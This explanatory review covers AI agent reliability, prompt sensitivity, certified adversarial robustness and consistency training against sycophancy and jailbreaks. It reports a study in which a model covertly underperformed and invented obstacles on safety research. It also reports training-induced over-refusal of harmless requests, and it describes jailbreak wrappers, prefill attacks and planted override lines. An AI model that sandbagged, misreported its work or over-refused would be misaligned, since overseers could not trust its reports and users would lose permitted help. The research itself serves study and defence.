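| Model | Accuracy | Tasks with mixed results, out of 26 | Tool faults | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 10 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 8 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 6 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
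| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 6 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 4 | 1.00 | 0.92 |

Rabanser and colleagues find that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. In both pairs of Gemini models here, the smaller Flash had fewer mixed tasks than the Pro, but the difference was two tasks each time, which could easily be chance.

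The small models also score as consistent partly because they fail the same tasks every time. Claude 3 Haiku had 16 successes and seven mixed tasks, so it must have failed every attempt at 16 or more of the 26 tasks, whereas GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on 18 or 19. Under the formula for outcome consistency, an agent with overall accuracy a can't score below (2a − 1)². That minimum is zero at 50% accuracy but 0.55 at 12.9%, Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy on GAIA. The measure therefore favours agents that nearly always fail or nearly always succeed, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy.

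The GAIA results are better evidence for their explanation. GPT-5.5 answered more questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was less consistent (0.60 against 0.73), and the floor is close to zero for both. It also had the lowest consistency of all 15 models in both the types of action it took (0.71) and their order (0.53). Every model was more consistent in its types of action than in their order, a pattern Rabanser and colleagues call "what but not when".

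### Two years of progress

The headline finding of the study is that reliability has risen much less than accuracy over 24 months. Reliability here is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, where predictability measures how well an agent's stated confidence in its work matches its success. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* averages the scores over both benchmarks. These are its figures for the oldest and newest models in the study:

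| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 |

Predictability accounts for almost four fifths of the rise in reliability, and much of that may result from higher accuracy. An agent that always reported 90% confidence would score 0.35 for predictability if it succeeded on 20% of tasks and 0.83 if it succeeded on 80%, without getting any better at predicting which tasks it would fail. Gemini 3.5 Flash is no better than Claude 3 Haiku at giving its successes higher confidence than its failures, and both are close to chance. Consistency and robustness, the two components that measure stability, rose by only 0.05 each.

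That comparison is between a small Anthropic model and a Google one, so it can't isolate the effect of time. Google's larger models did become steadier. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, outcome consistency rose from 0.73 to 0.83 on GAIA, and the number of mixed tasks on τ-bench fell from ten to six.

In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan discuss how they might be wrong. Reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, but it could still be improving quickly, since a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years. They don't expect a straight line, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Reliability might also stop mattering once accuracy is high enough, but for high-stakes unsupervised work they put that threshold at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy,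 far above any score in these tables.

The post's range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency is too low because the original formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, however lopsided the mix. After the correction, the 15 averages range from 55% to 87%. The team also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file in their working directory or from websites that host copies of the benchmark, and blocked access to both before the final version.

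The study is also limited to two benchmarks, with one scaffold (the software that runs the model in a loop and gives it tools) for each. Running the models at temperature zero removes a source of variation that many deployed agents have. With only 26 τ-bench tasks, each task accounts for nearly four percentage points, so small differences in that table mean little.

### Changes that should alter the answer

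Rabanser and colleagues changed only things that an agent should ignore, but Golsefid also included questions that have no answer. She started from 100 school arithmetic problems and made 4,473 variants in seven families, with five levels each. The next table gives the percentage correct for the six families that don't change the right answer, with larger edits weighted more heavily.

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
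|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Paraphrase | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Typing errors and other noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Formatting | 98.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Padding | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| Conflicting instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

The two stronger models hardly react to anything except conflicting instructions. The figure people quote most often about prompt sensitivity is a swing of 76 percentage points from formatting alone, which Sclar and colleagues presented in 2024. That was the largest gap on a single task, so it isn't directly comparable with Golsefid's averages, but formatting changes moved the averages of o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash by half a point or less. None of her four models was new in 2026, and trivial edits still affect newer ones. In the tool-calling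 tests by Chen and colleagues, such edits changed the result on about 3% of tasks for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The conflicting instructions range from a mild suggestion to a line written to look like an administrator's command to override the task. Golsefid counts an answer as right only if the model ignores them. This scoring is reasonable if a stranger planted the text, but a user who wanted the sum done differently would find the same behaviour stubborn.

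In the seventh family, no number is correct, and the reply should state this. Golsefid used GPT-4o mini to grade how clearly each reply did so.

| Why the question has no answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| Essential information is missing | 92–95% |
| It relies on fabricated evidence | 78–90% |
| The value isn't knowable yet | 36–74% |
| It involves something that doesn't exist | 33–67% |
| Its premise is impossible | 7–8% for three models, 47% for Phi-4-mini |

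When a problem made no sense, such as one asking how many apples are left after a girl eats seven of her five, three of the four models nearly always did the arithmetic and returned a number. This is excessive invariance, meaning that the models' behaviour stayed the same when it should have changed. Greater ability didn't prevent it. The best model at ordinary problems, o4-mini, scored about as badly as GPT-4o mini, while the smallest and weakest model did best.

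The prompt may be partly responsible, because it told every model to return a final number in a fixed format. But it can't be the whole explanation, since the models usually objected to missing information under the same instructions. A model that goes straight to the arithmetic will get stuck if a quantity is missing, but it can often finish the calculation without detecting an impossible premise.

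Overall accuracy in Golsefid's study drops sharply at the fifth and highest level, to 65% for o4-mini and between 41% and 46% for the other models. Much of this drop comes from the impossible premises, which appear only at that level, so it doesn't show that heavier rewording makes the models less accurate.

### A change of purpose

In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI tested what happens when a task's purpose changes, not just its wording. Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research (work to make AI more capable). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

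A model can reasonably consider a task's purpose when deciding whether to help. Its effort on work it has accepted should stay the same, and so should its honesty about work it hasn't done. A completion rate alone can't distinguish an open refusal from quiet sabotage, so a framing test also has to record what the model told the user.

### Why wording matters

Prompt sensitivity has several possible causes, and they predict different patterns of error. The simplest is that the model was nearly undecided to begin with. Let h stand for the numbers that represent the prompt inside the network, and let s(h) be the model's margin, the log-probability of its preferred answer minus that of the runner-up. A rewording changes h by some amount Δh. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the function as a straight line over short distances, gives

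s(h + Δh) ≈ s(h) + ∇s(h) · Δh

The gradient ∇s(h) measures how strongly the margin depends on each number in h. The answer flips if the last term, ∇s(h)·Δh, is negative and larger in size than s(h). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of that term can't exceed ‖∇s(h)‖ × ‖Δh‖, so the answer is stable if the model represents paraphrases almost identically or if its margin barely depends on how those representations differ.

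Suppose a question has two possible answers, and rewording it lowers the model's margin (the log-odds of its original answer) by 0.5. If the model gave that answer a probability of 52%, the margin was only 0.08, so the probability falls to 40% and the model switches to the other answer. If the probability was 95%, the margin was 2.94, so the same change lowers the probability only to 92% and the model keeps its answer.

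This account explains why sensitivity varies from question to question, but not why the network represents two paraphrases differently. The approximation may also fail when a rewording changes h a lot. Near-ties alone probably don't explain why 14 of the 15 models in the Princeton study did worse on GAIA after rewording. Near-ties should flip in both directions, with some wrong answers becoming right, so about half the models should have done as well or better.

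One-sided losses suggest that the original wording had an advantage. GAIA's questions are public, so models may have been trained on them, and Golsefid cites earlier work suggesting that models often reproduce familiar procedures instead of reasoning. Typing errors and dropped details would also produce one-sided losses. Testing models on careful paraphrases of new, unpublished questions would help separate these causes by ruling out familiarity.

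Scoring methods may also make a model's answers seem to change when they hardly do. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), Hua, Tang and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They found that much of the apparent sensitivity came from rigid scoring methods, such as requiring an exact match or comparing the probabilities of fixed answer strings, which penalise correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. When a language model judged the meaning of the answers instead, scores varied much less between templates and the ranking of the models was more stable.

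This objection applies to GAIA, which requires answers to match a reference, with some allowance for formatting. A casually worded question might well get "about two million" where the reference has an exact figure. The objection is much weaker for τ-bench, which checks the final state of a database and ignores how the agent phrased its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro still lost 16% of its accuracy there after rewording, and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 21%. Lenient judges can also make the opposite error, accepting two answers as equivalent when they differ in a way that matters. If another program has to read the output, an answer in the wrong format is a real failure.

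Small differences also accumulate over an agent's steps. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a reworded GAIA question can lead an agent to a different web search, so that every later step builds on different material, while τ-bench allows only a few valid sequences of actions. If a rewording has a 2% chance of diverting the agent at each step, it will divert about 18% of ten-step runs. An agent could therefore be nearly invariant at each step and still give noticeably different results over a whole task.

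## Guarantees against small input changes, and the danger of ignoring too much

GPT-4o's casual rewordings lowered most agents' scores, although nobody had picked them to cause mistakes. Someone who searches for a damaging change can often find a far smaller one. Researchers learned this from image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. In 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade trained classifiers by calculating a change to the input. Christian Szegedy and colleagues independently found that the change could be too faint to see, and they named the altered pictures adversarial examples.

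Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the small input changes that fool a classifier take little computation to find but rarely arise by chance. A fragile classifier can therefore score well when tested with random noise.

Two common measures of the size of a change to an image are the ℓ₂ norm and the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ₂ norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change with an ℓ₂ norm of 1 could move one value all the way from 0 to 1, or move about 1,000 values by 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

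### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training puts an attacker inside the training process. It looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a training image, y is its correct label, δ is the change, ε is the largest change allowed, and E is the average over the training data. The inner part finds the change that increases the loss most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) calls this problem intractable for modern networks, partly because the inner search covers a continuous space with very many dimensions. In practice, training takes a few steps in the direction that increases the loss and uses the resulting change. A better search might find a more damaging change, so the method gives no guarantee. Many published defences looked strong until researchers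 tried better attacks.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests such models with a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 of the leaderboard's adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the most robust model classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, and 75.3% when the attacks may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the corresponding figures are 78.8% and 62.1%, with a limit of 4/255. The 30 ImageNet models are on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary networks with the same architecture.

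The leaderboard may miss recent progress, since its newest model dates from 2024. But further gains seem to require far more computation. Brau and colleagues describe a CIFAR-10 model whose developers used 300 million generated images to reach 74% accuracy under attack. The developers estimated that getting close to the ceiling of about 90% would take roughly a billion times as much computation.

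### Limiting how fast the output can change

A guarantee needs a limit that holds whatever the attacker tries. The straight-line approximation that helped explain flipped answers can't supply one, because it may fail for larger changes. A Lipschitz constant can. A function F has Lipschitz constant L if

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′

This means that moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than L times that distance.

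Suppose L is 1 and a classifier gives "cat" a score of 0.9, "dog" 0.2 and everything else less. The smallest output change that closes the 0.7 gap between "cat" and "dog" moves each score by 0.35, for a total distance of √(0.35² + 0.35²), or about 0.5. Because L is 1, no input change smaller than that can make "dog" catch up. In general, if m is the gap between the top two scores, the answer can't change within an ℓ₂ radius of m/(L√2) around the input.

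Calculating this radius takes a single run of the network. Deciding exactly whether any input change of a given size alters the network's answer is much harder, because the problem is NP-complete for a common type of network and no known method solves it efficiently for large ones.

Keeping L small is difficult because the constants of successive layers multiply. Ten layers that can each double a difference give a bound of 1,024, even if no real input ever gets stretched that much. Designers therefore build layers with a constant of 1, often from orthogonal matrices, which can rotate their input but not stretch it. Brau and colleagues compare such a network with an ordinary one on the same CIFAR-10 picture. The ordinary network had a gap of 10.2 between its top two scores, but a change of about 0.07 to the picture was enough to close it because the scores could change quickly with the input.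 The constrained network had a certified radius of 0.24, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.34.

### Randomised smoothing, step by step

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without restricting the network at all. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any base classifier f and turn it into a smoothed classifier g. For each image, g returns the class that f would pick most often after the addition of Gaussian noise, which shifts every pixel value by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Their procedure has four steps:

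1. Make 100 noisy copies of the image, run f on each and note the most common class.
2. Make another 100,000 noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Use the count to calculate p, a lower bound on the probability that f picks that class. The bound holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above ½, certify the answer within an ℓ₂ radius of R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

The first batch is separate because using the same votes to choose the class and estimate its probability would bias the estimate upwards. Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function (CDF), converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean.

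Suppose σ is 0.5 and about 90,300 of the 100,000 copies get the answer "cat". The lower bound p is then 0.9. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The noisy copies form a cloud of points around the image, and changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud by δ. Cohen and colleagues prove that, of all the base classifiers that label at least 90% of the original cloud "cat", the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, 1.28 standard deviations from the centre. After the move, its share of "cat" votes is Φ(1.28 − ‖δ‖/σ). That share is 75% for a change of size 0.3, 61% for 0.5, and 50% for 0.64, where "cat" can lose its majority. Every other such classifier keeps at least that share.

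The noise is far larger than the attack. On a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical ℓ₂ norm of about 194, some 300 times the certified radius. The base classifier has to recognise images through this noise, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. More noise allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy.

Certifying a large radius also takes many copies. Even if every copy gets the same answer, p stays slightly below 1, so 1,000 copies can certify a radius of at most about 2.5σ, and 100,000 copies about 3.8σ.

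### How much researchers can certify

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the leading certified methods for ℓ₂ changes. Both have improved. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) trained the base classifier for smoothing to represent an image similarly at different noise levels. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled a Lipschitz network to two billion weights. The table gives the share of ImageNet test images that each system classified correctly with a certificate of at least the stated radius.

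| System | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Cost of certifying one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues (2019) | 49% | 37% | 110 seconds |
| Smoothing, Lei and colleagues (2025) | 64% | 51% | 101 seconds |
| Lipschitz network, Hu and colleagues (2026) | not reported | 22% | one run of the network |

At radius 1, smoothing certifies more than twice as many images as the Lipschitz network. The Lipschitz network trained for that radius classifies only 41% of unaltered images correctly, but it needs no noisy copies and its certificates don't depend on chance. Smoothing can take less computation than the table shows. A smaller model by Lei and colleagues takes 6 seconds with 10,000 copies and still certifies 45% of images at radius 1.

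These radii are small. A change with an ℓ₂ norm of 1, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image, moves each value by less than one brightness step out of 255. RobustBench's ImageNet limit of 4/255 per value allows changes with an ℓ₂ norm of up to about 6, so its 62% and the 51% here measure protection against very different attacks.

### What a certificate doesn't cover

A certificate guarantees that an answer is stable, but wrong answers can be just as stable, so researchers report the share of images that are both certified and correct.

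The guarantee also covers only one kind of change. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness doesn't yet make a model secure, describes smoothing's guarantees as applying to additive perturbations, meaning numbers added to the pixel values. Rotating a photograph slightly can change the pixel values by much more than 0.64 in total, though a person would see the same scene. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed classifier g. A company that certified g but then ran f alone, to avoid processing the noisy copies, would get no protection from the certificate.

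Even within the radius, an attacker can make g abstain by moving the image to a point where the vote is nearly tied. In everyday use g draws fewer copies than it does for certification, too few to determine which class is ahead when the vote is that close. For a system that has to respond, such as a car's braking system, frequent abstention could be as bad as a wrong answer.

Finally, the theorems assume exact real numbers, but computers round them. Brau and colleagues describe how Tobler and colleagues exploited flaws in a published certification program for Lipschitz networks. The program certified a model as robust within a radius of 1.58 on 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits, although nearly all of the images had adversarial examples within that radius. Another common error is to estimate L with a method that approaches the true value from below. Stopping the method early makes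 the estimate too small and the certified radius too large.

### Changing the picture but not the answer

An attack can also change what a picture shows while leaving the classifier's output the same. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built an ImageNet classifier that can run backwards. It turns a picture into a list of as many numbers as the picture has pixel values. The first 1,000 are the class scores, and the rest don't affect the classification. The researchers combined the scores from one picture with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second picture but had exactly the scores of the first.

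The network got 70.5% of ImageNet's validation images right, about the same as two standard networks of the time. A gradual search produced similar pictures for ResNet-152, an ordinary network that can't be run backwards, though the scores matched only approximately.

Strictly, only the scores are unchanged, although Jacobsen and colleagues describe the hidden activations that way. In a network that can run backwards, two different pictures can't share all their activations. The numbers that the classifier ignored still held the information about what the second picture showed. The researchers attribute this to cross-entropy, the standard training objective, which rewards a network for finding features that predict the label but not for using all of them. To fix this, they train a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored numbers, while training the main network to keep information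 about the label out of those numbers.

However, letting an attacker swap in a completely different picture gives them a lot of freedom. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) note in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that with unlimited changes, an attacker could simply replace an 8 with any other digit that the classifier mistakes for an 8. They therefore looked for changes within the size limits that robust models were claimed to handle.

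The researchers used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, because it was the only image task on which models had become robust to sizeable changes. For each of 100 digits, a program searched for the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used that image to alter the original within a set limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 images each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit. The labels were reliable, since everyone gave the same answer on 98 of 100 unaltered images.

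| Largest change to any pixel value | Successful alterations by the program | Successful alterations by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Other researchers had already proved that one model would give the original, correct label for 87% of MNIST's test images under every change of up to 0.4. On the 100 images the program made within that limit, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human labellers 63% of the time. It agreed with them on 12% of the handmade images.

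Any classifier that always kept its original answer would score the same 63% and 12%, because people changed their answers on 37% and 88% of the images. The proof was sound, but it guaranteed that the model's answer would stay the same even when it should have changed. Ordinary robustness tests don't detect this error because they count the original label as correct for every image within the limit.

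Less robust models did better. On the program's successful alterations at 0.4, an ordinary network gave the new answer 51% of the time, compared with 8% to 27% for five robust networks.

### Why no classifier can avoid the conflict

Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, have different correct answers, and a classifier f has a certificate at x₁ with a radius larger than the distance between them. Then f(x₂) = f(x₁), so f must be wrong on at least one of the two. Better training can't change this, because it follows from the certificate and the correct answers alone.

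Choosing a radius smaller than the distance to the nearest input with a different correct answer avoids the contradiction, but the guarantee then doesn't cover larger harmless changes. Tramèr and colleagues show an ℓ₂ change of 22 that replaces the hermit crab in an ImageNet photograph with a strawberry. Random speckle of the same size is imperceptible. A classifier that ignores every change of that size will miss the strawberry, but if its certified radius is smaller, it has no guarantee against the speckle.

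A better measure of distance would solve the problem if it always put inputs with the same correct answer closer together than inputs with different correct answers. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as the original task, because anyone who had it could classify a new picture perfectly by finding the nearest labelled example.

For present-day image classifiers, the conflict is mostly a warning against seeking robustness to much larger changes. The certified ImageNet radii in the table are around 1, far below the 22 needed for the strawberry. An ℓ∞ change of 16/255 can make a cat look like a patterned shower curtain, but RobustBench limits changes to 4/255. Still, the harm may begin at radii too small to force a mistake. In the MNIST experiments, even networks trained to resist changes of less than 0.1 did worse on the altered digits than undefended networks.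 Adding shifted and rotated digits to the training data made the robust networks agree more with the human labels, but those trained against large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

### Why text is harder

With images, a researcher can shrink the radius until no meaningful change fits inside it. This doesn't work for text, because even the smallest possible change, a single edit, can reverse the meaning. Adding one character turns "give 5 mg" into "give 50 mg", and a certificate that covers any one-character edit would require a dose checker to treat both instructions the same way. But a faithful paraphrase can replace nearly every word, so the kind of rewording that lowered the agents' scores would be far outside any practical radius.

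Sentences also vary in length, so they can't be compared position by position, as images can be compared pixel by pixel. Edit distance handles differences in length but ignores meaning. A language model could instead convert each sentence into a vector, and the distance between vectors could serve as the measure. This might track meaning better, but the guarantee would depend on how well that model represents meaning, and a perfect measure would again be as hard to build as a perfect classifier.

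Some certificates exist for text. Brau and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues that bounds each layer's Lipschitz constant with respect to edit distance. One run of the network then gives a number of edits guaranteed not to change its output. The method doesn't suit transformers well because attention multiplies the input by itself, so, like the curve x², it has no maximum slope and isn't Lipschitz. Researchers have designed substitutes for attention, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, the older design for images.

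Smoothing avoids that obstacle because it assumes nothing about the base classifier, and the network that Lei and colleagues used is a transformer. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) notes that smoothing doesn't require Gaussian noise or continuous data. For text, the noise could delete or replace random words. But deleting the word "not" does more damage than speckling a photograph. The vote also needs a short list of possible answers, which a spam filter has but a chatbot that writes free text doesn't.

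Chatbot developers therefore usually have to choose which changes the model should ignore, such as typing errors or flattery, and train it on examples, without proof that it will always ignore them. Excessive invariance is a risk here too. For instance, a model that has learned to resist manipulative requests may also refuse harmless ones that resemble them.

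## Training a model to ignore irrelevant cues

Suppose a user writes "I like answer A, but what do you think?" and then asks what 2+2 is, offering (A) 5 and (B) 4. A sycophantic model, which agrees with a user's stated view even when that view is wrong, may answer A here although it answers B when the user states no preference. Its developers could train it on correct answers, but they would have to collect those answers and replace them whenever their guidelines changed. Consistency training instead uses the model's own behaviour on the question alone, called the clean prompt, as the target. It trains the model to treat the wrapped prompt, which includes the user's remark, like the clean one.

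### Matching the answer

James Chua and colleagues introduced bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) in 2024. It works on what the model writes:

1. Give the model the clean prompt and save its reply, which here is "B".
2. Add the user's remark to make the wrapped prompt.
3. Adjust the weights so that the model becomes more likely to give the saved reply to the wrapped prompt.

If the saved reply consists of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

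L_BCT = −Σ log p_θ(yₜ | wrapped prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p_θ is the model's probability under its current weights θ. If the model gives "B" a probability of 0.4 after the wrapped prompt, the loss is −ln 0.4, or 0.92. At a probability of 0.95 it is 0.05.

The formula doesn't contain the correct answer, so BCT can also spread mistakes. If the model had wrongly answered A to the clean prompt, BCT would train it to answer A to the wrapped one too.

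### Matching the activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which works on the numbers inside the network. Its loss is

L_ACT = average over t and l of ‖h_θ,t,l(wrapped) − sg(h_θ₀,t,l(clean))‖²

Here h is the residual stream at token t after layer l, θ₀ stands for the weights before training, and sg is the stop-gradient. If the residual stream had only two numbers, (1, 2) on the clean prompt and (1.5, 1) on the wrapped one, that position would contribute 0.5² + 1² = 1.25.

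The average covers only the ending the two prompts share, which in the example is the question and its options. Those tokens are identical in both prompts, but their activations also depend on the tokens before them, including the user's remark. When Irpan and colleagues tried to match every position, the model's behaviour diverged. Using only the shared ending made training more stable, but it weakens ACT against cues at the end of the prompt, because the shared ending may then be a single closing token.

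The stop-gradient explicitly marks the clean activations as constants, which they already are because they come from the old weights θ₀. If the target weren't fixed, training could lower the loss by moving the clean activations towards the wrapped ones, or by giving all prompts similar activations, and either would make the model worse.

### Results on sycophancy

Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues checked whether matching activations would help. They tested Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, with a user suggesting a wrong answer. The model avoided the suggested answer 49% of the time. Copying in the activations from the same prompt without the suggestion raised this to 65% when done at one layer and 86% when done at every layer. Some of the remaining 14% were ordinary mistakes, in which the model would have chosen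 the same wrong answer without the suggestion.

Training with ACT raised the same model only to 64%, a gain about two fifths as large as the one from copying. The table gives the share of questions on which each model avoided the suggested wrong answer.

| Model | Untrained | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 64.0% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 82.4% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 73.3% | 74.0% |
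| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 80.1% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 86.7% | 89.2% |

The two methods did about equally well, and neither changed accuracy on the unmodified questions by more than 2.5 percentage points. Training Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, rather than on its own, cut its accuracy from 90% to 66%, which is good evidence for using a model's own answers.

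### Jailbreaks and over-refusal

A jailbreak is a prompt that disguises a harmful request so that a model answers a request it would normally refuse. In consistency training, the bare request is called the clean prompt and the disguise is called the wrapper. Irpan and colleagues used wrappers including role-play, added text, and long lists of harmless requests that hid the harmful one. They kept only the pairs in which the model refused the clean prompt and answered the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 examples per model.

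On ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests, BCT cut the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. The next table shows the average success rate across ClearHarm and a second set of attacks, along with the share of harmless requests that the model still answered.

| Training of Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 93.8% |
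| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| ACT and BCT together | 6.6% | 75.7% |
| Replies from Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.6% | 85.1% |

BCT blocked far more attacks than ACT, but the BCT-trained model also refused about a quarter of harmless requests, up from 6%. This over-refusal arose because every example in the jailbreak training ended in a refusal. A model that refuses anything resembling a jailbreak satisfies the loss as well as one that recognises the harmful request inside it. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks to the training data would solve the problem, but they didn't test this.

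The one-quarter figure overstates what an ordinary user would see. The test used only 191 harmless requests, all of which look harmful. The researchers also chose the version of each model that best balanced safety and helpfulness on other tests, and some milder versions refused less. For Gemma 3 27B, the chosen version cut the average success rate of attacks from 66% to 15%, while the share of harmless requests answered fell only from 95% to 91%.

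The last row of the table suggests that a model's own replies are not always the best targets. More attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash when it was trained on replies from its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, than when it was trained with BCT, but its helpfulness fell by less than half as much. Gemini 2.0 Flash was only one generation older, so its replies may still have been good enough.

### Matching attention and MLP layers

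In each transformer layer, several attention heads draw on earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, built a training method for each:

- Attention consistency training (AttCT) reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each head's attention pattern on the clean prompt and on the wrapped one.
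- MLP consistency training (MLPCT) reduces the cosine distance, 1 − a·b/(‖a‖‖b‖), between the MLP's activations a on the clean prompt and b on the wrapped one.

The sycophancy tests covered five open models with 4 to 27 billion weights. They measured how much more often each model picked a wrong answer when the user suggested that answer. The result for each model is this increase after training divided by the increase before training.

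| Method | What it matches | Share of the suggestion's effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| BCT | The reply | 78% |
| ACT | The residual stream | 4% |
| MLPCT | MLP activations | 19% |
| AttCT | Attention patterns | 2% |

None of the methods did nearly as well on a different sycophancy test, with questions about politics, philosophy and AI research. A model with no sycophancy would agree with the user 50% of the time on this test. The untrained models agreed 90% of the time, and the trained models 78% to 84%.

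BCT's poor result is hard to reconcile with Irpan and colleagues' finding that it matched ACT. The jailbreak results also conflict. In Gautam and colleagues' study, BCT left the average jailbreak success rate on ClearHarm unchanged at about 35%. AttCT reduced the average to 27%, but it raised the rate from 6% to 27% on one model that had initially refused almost everything. The study's jailbreak training used wrapped versions of only 65 to 175 harmful requests per model, so BCT may have had too little data to learn from. A single study's ranking of these methods is weak evidence of which works best.

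Matching activations can't train a model to resist a prefill attack, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply. Tokens draw only on earlier tokens, so the added words don't change the prompt's activations, and the loss is zero from the start. BCT can still train the model on what to write after those words. In Gautam and colleagues' tests on 50 harmful requests, prefilling raised compliance by 52 percentage points for a Llama model and 36 for a Gemma model before BCT, and did not raise it for either model after BCT.

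### Do the methods change the model in the same way?

Irpan and colleagues tracked both losses while training Gemma 3 4B. The distance between clean and wrapped activations rose during BCT, and the BCT loss hardly fell during ACT. Yet each method reduced sycophancy by more than 11 percentage points, so they probably changed the network in different ways to produce similar behaviour. This is plausible because many different activations can lead to the answer "B", and BCT doesn't specify which.

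Gautam and colleagues compared how each method shifted the same model's activations on average. The shifts from ACT, AttCT and MLPCT pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.75 to 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The shift from BCT was unrelated to the others in the middle layers and partly opposed to them in later layers. However, BCT had barely reduced sycophancy in their Gemma 3 4B model, so a successful BCT run may shift activations differently.

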